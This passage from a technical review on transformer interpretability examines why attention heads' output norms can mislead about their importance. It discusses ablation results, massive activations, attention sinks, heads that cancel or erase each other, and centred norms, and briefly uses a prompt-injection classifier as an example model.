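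A head's large contribution to a correct decision didn't mean that the decision depended on that head. Among heads chosen on harmless prompts, removing the six chosen by the combined score caused 9 more false alarms and 138 more missed attacks. Removing those chosen by direction alone caused 47 fewer false alarms and 273 more missed attacks. If these heads had been responsible for passing harmless prompts, removing them should have caused many false alarms.

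### Choosing heads by what their norm follows

Researchers also use the norm to find heads connected with a particular property of the text. To look for components that process narrative, Liu and colleagues scored 13,530 short texts for narrativity, the extent to which a text has agents, a sequence of events and a vivid world. They selected every head whose average output norm had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with that score. They used the same method to select feed-forward neurons, based on each neuron's activation, and features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split the residual stream into many directions.

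If a selected set of components is specifically involved in processing narrative, removing it should raise the loss more on texts with higher narrativity. They tested this on 394 other texts, which human annotators had scored. The table gives the correlation between narrativity and the rise in loss, with the number of removed components in brackets:

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
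| GPT-2 small | −0.01 (2) | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.83 (695) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 (3) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.86 (2,529) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 (28) | 0.65 (4,157) | 0.84 (1,211) |

Random sets of heads gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.06, so the selected heads had some specific effect in Gemma and Llama but none in GPT-2 small. The effect on generated stories was also weak. Removing the three Gemma heads lowered the agency score of the model's stories by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.13 points, and removing the selected sparse features lowered it by 1.86.

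The result doesn't show that heads matter less to narrative than neurons do, because the sets differ greatly in size and Liu and colleagues warn that their method may favour some kinds of component. A feature's activation measures how much of one direction is present, whereas a head's norm combines everything the head writes in any direction. A head could write longer vectors on stories because of their punctuation or vocabulary rather than because it processes the narrative, and the norm alone isn't enough to tell which.

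The study shows that a norm can track a property closely in a head that has little specific effect on how the model handles that property. The two GPT-2 heads met the correlation threshold, but removing them didn't raise the loss more on narrative texts than on others.

### Later heads read only some directions

Much of a head's influence passes through the attention of later heads, and a small part of its output can be enough to redirect that attention. A later head scores a source position $j$ from position $i$ using the product $x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. Ignoring normalisation, if an earlier head adds $h$ to the stream at position $i$, the product changes by

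$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(h\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs per head and a residual stream of 768 entries. Any part of $h$ at right angles to all 64 directions $u_k$ has no effect on this score, however long it is. If $h$ points in a random direction, the part that can affect the later head's query has, on average, only a twelfth of the squared length of $h$.

Each decision depends on even fewer directions. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small on the name-copying task from the section on ablation. They split each attention score into its 64 terms and discarded the largest group of terms that together added nothing to the score. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. This method tends to produce low counts because positive and negative terms cancel and are discarded together,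 so the count by itself doesn't show that the remaining directions control the attention.

They therefore removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay in those directions. The cosine between the stream vector before and after the edit was generally above 0.999, and its norm typically changed by less than 1%, so the removed part was less than about 5% as long as the stream vector. Even so, almost every such edit they tested made the model worse at choosing the right name, and adding the same part a second time instead of removing it made the model better.

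Franco and Crovella also show that the rest of an output can obscure the part that matters. When they counted all 64 directions, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the attention of a name-copying head, but counting only the few important ones made a layer 8 head that previous research had linked to the task stand out.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, narrow the signals further by considering each combination of an earlier component and a single direction separately. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals they identified used only one direction. Removing sets of these signals left the stream's norm almost unchanged and its cosine similarity to the original stream close to 0.99, but often changed performance on the name task. In *Talking Heads* (2024), scaling one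 component of an earlier head's output was enough to switch a name-copying head's attention from one name to the other.

Such small signals can have large effects because the softmax amplifies differences between scores. If two names have equal scores and share all the attention, raising one score by 3 increases its weight from 50% to 95%. The later head then copies a different name. Projecting the earlier head's output onto the vocabulary would miss this effect, but a gradient would include it because gradients account for how that output changes the later head's attention.

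Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, look for heads that communicate using a score that ignores size. They compare the set of directions one head can write to with the set a later head can read from, and add up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap, and two random sets would score about 5. Rescaling a head's weights doesn't change the score.

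The overlap score was compared with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which is based on the size of the product of the two heads' matrices and gives more weight to directions with large singular values. The two scores agreed well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either score the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. The overlap score picked out known pairs of cooperating heads more clearly than the composition score did, which supports using direction to find possible connections. But the overlap score depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether a head writes anything in the shared directions on a given text.

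### Heads that lower the right answer

The norm has no sign, so it can't distinguish a head that supports the right answer from one that opposes it. When Michel and colleagues removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. The gradient score has the same limitation because it takes the absolute value of $-g\cdot y$, which is positive for helpful outputs and negative for harmful ones.

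A head that lowers the logit of the right answer on one task may still improve the model's predictions overall. *Copy Suppression* examines a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of tokens the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and reduces its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name-copying task, the right answer is a name that already appears in the text, so the head lowers that name's logit too, but it reduces the model's loss across ordinary text.

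A list of the highest-ranked tokens in a head's output can miss suppression. In the name-copying example that *VISIT* plots, the suppressing head ranks "Mary", the right answer, last in the vocabulary.

The copy-suppressing head's influence is also concentrated in a small part of the text. The 5% of predictions it affected most accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. An average norm over all positions does not show this, because it weights each position by how much the head writes there rather than by how much that output affects the prediction.

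Opposing heads also appear in larger models. For each letter that Qwen3-14B wrote at the start of a diagnosis code, Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred it to the alternatives. He scored each head by its effect on this choice minus its effect at positions where the model wasn't choosing a code. Removing the eight lowest-scoring heads increased the preference by 36%. Removing the lowest 40 instead reduced it by 89%, because the larger set included heads with strong effects on the model's predictions in general, which can score low after the subtraction.

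The sign can also change from one text to the next. In the prompt-injection classifier, one head in the last layer gave the strongest push towards "attack" on some correctly passed prompts and towards "harmless" on others. A signed average over all prompts would understate the influence of such a head because its opposing effects partly cancel.

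## Large outputs that carry little information

A head may write long vectors that are nearly the same on every text and so carry almost no information. Other long outputs do carry information, but little of it stays in the residual stream because another head cancels them or a later block removes them. Subtracting a head's average output before taking the norm corrects for constant outputs, but not for cancellation or removal.

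### Attention that works as a bias

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in many language models, a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one LLaMA2-7B example, at most four entries out of about 40,000 qualified as massive. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. The massive entries occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

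Sun and colleagues replaced these entries in the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average values. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks:

| Massive entries | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
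| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The models can't work without these entries, but they need only the average values. The entries therefore have enormous influence but carry almost no information about the text.

These entries belong to the residual stream, but they also produce a constant in the heads' outputs. They dominate the stream vectors at their positions, so layer normalisation makes those vectors nearly identical, as it does for other sinks, and the value vectors that a head computes from them are nearly identical too. If $C$ is the set of these positions, the head's output before the projection splits into two sums:

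$$z_i = \sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_{j\notin C}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

From the third layer of LLaMA2-7B onwards, most of the attention goes to $C$. The first sum is nearly identical at every receiving position and across texts, so it acts like a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds regardless of its input. The evidence consists of plots for three layers and a few short prompts, and doesn't show how much of a typical head's norm comes from this constant. Still, a large norm isn't evidence that a head carries information unless someone has checked that the head's output varies.

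Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value vector in every head. Most of the attention went to the extra key, the massive activations disappeared, and perplexity stayed the same. Adding a learned constant to every output, outside the softmax, did not remove the massive activations. The model therefore seems to need a constant that each position can draw on through attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this view, in which the sink acts as a fixed bias that doesn't depend on the input. The description holds only while the attention weight on the sink stays the same, because a weight that changes with the text can carry information.

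In most language models the sink's value vector is short, so the constant it adds to the head's output is small and may even shorten that output. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors point partly against those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. Suppose the sink's vector has length 1 and the other tokens alone would give an output of length 2, with the same cosine between them. The head's output has length 1 if the sink gets all the attention, 0.81 if it gets 76%, and 1 again if it gets 52%. Two outputs can therefore have the same norm even though one contains nothing from the other tokens and the other gives them almost half the weight. Shrinking the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity, so even a short value vector can affect predictions.

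Sinks can also supply most of a head's output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures sinks among the image tokens of models that take both images and text. In models with full attention, these sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was 3% to 16% as long as the output. Some layers of Gemma-4 attend only to a window of nearby tokens and can't reach the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and their contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output. Removing it changed the output's direction, leaving a cosine of 0.02 to 0.67 with the original. If that contribution is nearly the same for every image, these outputs carry little information despite their ordinary norms, but the contribution's length alone can't show whether it is.

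### Constant attention weights

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested how much performance models lose when their attention weights no longer depend on the text. For each head in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, they averaged the attention pattern over many texts and used that average on every input. They then froze the models and trained a small classifier on each version for six language tasks. Making every head's weights constant lowered scores by 8% on average, and doing so for half the heads usually made little difference. Models that originally performed better lost more.

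For RoBERTa-base, they also replaced the weights with zeros, which amounts to removing the heads:

| Task | Original weights | Constant weights | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

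Hassid and colleagues fixed only the attention weights, so the heads' outputs could still vary with the text through the value vectors. A head that always attends to the previous token has the same weights on every input, but its output depends on that token and can identify it. On named entities, using constant weights lowered performance by 0.03, while removing the heads lowered it by 0.35, so heads with fixed weights can supply a lot of useful information. A large norm in such a head may reflect this information, but it isn't evidence that the head's attention adapts to the text.

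The classifier may also make the loss look smaller, because it uses every layer and can adapt to each version of the model. Constant weights harmed masked-word prediction more, raising log perplexity by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models had specialised in this task during training. ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, was already worse at predicting masked words, and its log perplexity rose by only 0.44.

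### Heads that cancel each other

Two heads in a layer can write long vectors that mostly cancel when the model adds them. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, found such pairs in three language models used for speech recognition. In this setup, the language model stays frozen, and a small trained network converts audio into vectors that the model can process like text.

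The two heads in each pair share their keys and value vectors but have separate queries and output projections. Given the same value vector, the second head's projection produces roughly the opposite of the first's, with a median cosine between −0.66 and −0.79. If the second head's version is $\lambda$ times as long, the pair's combined output from the speech is approximately

$$\sum_j \big(\alpha^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\,\alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\big)\, v_j W_O^{(1)}$$

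Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8. The first head puts weight 0.5 on the relevant word and 0.5 on irrelevant sound, while the second puts 0.1 on the word and 0.6 on the sound. Together they act like one head with weights of 0.42 and 0.02. The attention they share cancels, leaving most of the weight on the relevant word. In the Llama model, 64% to 67% of the pair's positive attention to speech fell on the word the model had just written, compared with 52% to 57% for the first head alone. The gain in the Ministral model was slight.

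Fedorchenko and Alumäe then blocked the heads' attention to the speech. The table gives the percentage of word errors over three training runs, which can exceed 100 because the model may insert extra words:

| Model | Intact | First head blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 45–56 | 3.8–7.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 58–149 | 15–39 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 5.1–13.8 | 3.3–4.2 |

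Blocking the first head alone does far more damage than blocking both, which Fedorchenko and Alumäe attribute to the second head's output being left uncancelled. Blocking only the second head left the error rate unchanged in the Gemma and Ministral models. Testing heads one at a time would make the first head look indispensable, although the Llama and Ministral models do fairly well when both heads are blocked from the speech. Norms measured before the output projection don't help find such pairs, because the opposition arises in the projection. Fedorchenko and Alumäe looked for one strongly opposed pair in each model, so the results don't show how common such pairs are.

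A head that opposes another can still carry information. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that help models learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds that some support the right answer while others oppose it. In one opposing head, almost all of the negative contribution came from the positions of the example answers. Shuffling the value vectors among positions while keeping the attention weights fixed sharply reduced that contribution, so the head's output depended on what those positions contained. On an antonym task, zeroing the same head lowered the right answer's logit, which means the head was helping on that task.

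Cancellation also occurs between different kinds of components. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended their norm method to feed-forward blocks in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They mapped each source's contribution before and after each step, and scored the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. Feed-forward blocks changed the maps by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, but the residual connection and the next normalisation step undid much of this change.

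One reason was that, in most layers, the vector that bypassed the feed-forward block was more than twice as long as the block's output. The other was that the block's largest entries tended to fall where the next normalisation step had small gains. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of entries with the smallest gains, the changes shrank to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2. They didn't measure the outputs of single heads, but a head that wrote mainly in those entries would likewise have a large output norm, and little of its output would reach the next block.

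### Outputs that later blocks remove

A norm taken when a head writes can't show how long the output will stay in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed outputs through a four-layer model called GELU-4L. If $h$ is a head's output and $R$ is the stream at some later point, the projection ratio

$$\frac{R\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}$$

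estimates the share of $h$ that is still present. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 just after the head wrote and stayed close to 1 through the second layer. After the third layer's attention block it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote against the earlier output, and together they typically removed 90.7% of it.

These later heads were responding to the output itself. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the stream vectors that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, the ratio after the block was 0.91 instead of 0.12.

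If the original output had length 10, typically only about 1.2 would be left after the erasure. The norm at the time of writing would still be 10, and correcting it for the size of the stream at that point would change the units but not account for the erasure. However, erasure doesn't show that the output was uninformative, because blocks in the first two layers could have used it before it disappeared. The norm overstates what is available to the last layers, but not necessarily what was available to the blocks just after the head.

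Erasure also distorts a head's direct contribution to the logits. On average, the erasing heads offset about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts on which the head seemed to support the model's answer, such as "bottom" rather than "top" for the position of something in a cupboard. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left its apparent contribution almost unchanged. The head therefore seems to write much the same thing along these directions whatever the text, so its output combines erasure with a constant part. This result is for one head in a small model, and they leave open how common such heads are.

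A milder form of removal is widespread in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of the seven model families they studied, what a layer adds to the residual stream has an average cosine of about −0.2 with what the previous layer added. They suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next uses context to remove the irrelevant ones, but they don't test this.

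In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found a less selective cause. Many models have feed-forward blocks in which a gate multiplies each neuron's signal. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero when the gate is closed, so a neuron that normally reinforces a direction then subtracts a little of it. Summed over all neurons, these subtractions oppose an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size. In all ten gated models tested, the effect on the previous layer's output was weaker than on the same layer's output at another token, so the blocks weren't specifically opposing what the previous layer had just written. When they gradually removed the negative part of the gate function during further training of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the usual function.

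The share of a head's output that feed-forward blocks remove varies widely with the output's direction, and the blocks amplify between a fifth and a third of directions instead of opposing them. Two heads with equal norms can therefore leave very different amounts in the stream after the next feed-forward block. A ranking by norm would be unaffected if every output lost the same share.

### Subtracting the average output

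A defender of the norm can reply that researchers should subtract each head's average output $\mu$ first. The result is the centred norm,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|h-\mu\|^2}$$

Suppose a head's average output has length 9 and the variation around it has a root-mean-square length of 1. The raw root-mean-square norm is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06, and the centred norm is 1. A second head has no constant part and a variation of 3, so both its norms are 3. The first head's raw norm is about three times the second's, but its centred norm is only a third as large. Since a constant carries no bits, the centred norm better indicates how much each head could convey. FLAP's pruning score uses the same correction.

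The constant part makes up 81/82, or 99%, of the first head's mean squared norm. Researchers seldom report this share for real heads. A constant part can be large enough to change a conclusion. Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtract each layer's average addition before comparing neighbouring layers, and in two of their models the subtraction changes the sign of the average cosine.

One average per head may not be enough. Let $m_s$ be the head's average output at positions where the current token is $s$. The mean squared norm then splits into three parts:

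$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m_s-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|h-m_s\|^2$$

The middle part depends only on the current token, but it varies, so the centred norm includes it. A head that wrote one fixed vector for each current token could have a large centred norm without bringing in information from the rest of the text.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict a head's output from its average behaviour towards the tokens in the text. They call the difference between the actual output and this prediction the mean-field deviation. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace every head's output with an average based on the current token without changing the loss, so a large output norm at that stage did not show that the head was using context. The replacement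 began to increase the loss around the time induction heads formed.

In trained models, many heads that researchers had already linked to learning from examples have some of the largest deviations. Adler and colleagues also used the size of the deviation to choose heads for function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. The heads they chose worked about as well as heads chosen by measuring causal effects, and finding them took a single forward pass. This is good evidence that the length of an output can be a useful guide once the predictable part is removed. However, the deviation is designed to exclude information that the average behaviour already predicts, so it measures the use of context rather than all the information a head carries.

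For cancellation, the defender can measure the norm of the layer's summed output as well as the norms of its heads. Suppose the varying part of one head's output has length 10 and another head writes −0.9 times the same vector. Their centred norms are 10 and 9, but the centred norm of their sum is 1. The comparison reveals the cancellation without showing which head to discount, and it doesn't cover anything that happens in later blocks. The two corrections help with different problems:

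| Why the norm is misleading | Subtracting the average | Measuring the layer's sum |
|---|---|---|
| The head writes the same vector on every input | Solves it | Doesn't help |
| The output depends only on the current token | Needs a separate average for each token | Doesn't help |
| Another head in the layer writes the opposite | Doesn't help | Reveals it, but gives no score for either head |
| The next normalisation step shrinks the largest entries | Doesn't help | Helps only if the entries are weighted by the gains |
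| Later blocks remove the output | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| The output takes only two values, far apart | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Subtracting the average can also make the norm a worse guide to the effect of deleting a head. In the example above, zeroing the first head removes a vector of length about 9, which later layers may depend on, as they depend on massive activations. It therefore makes sense to compare the raw norm with zero ablation and the centred norm with mean ablation.
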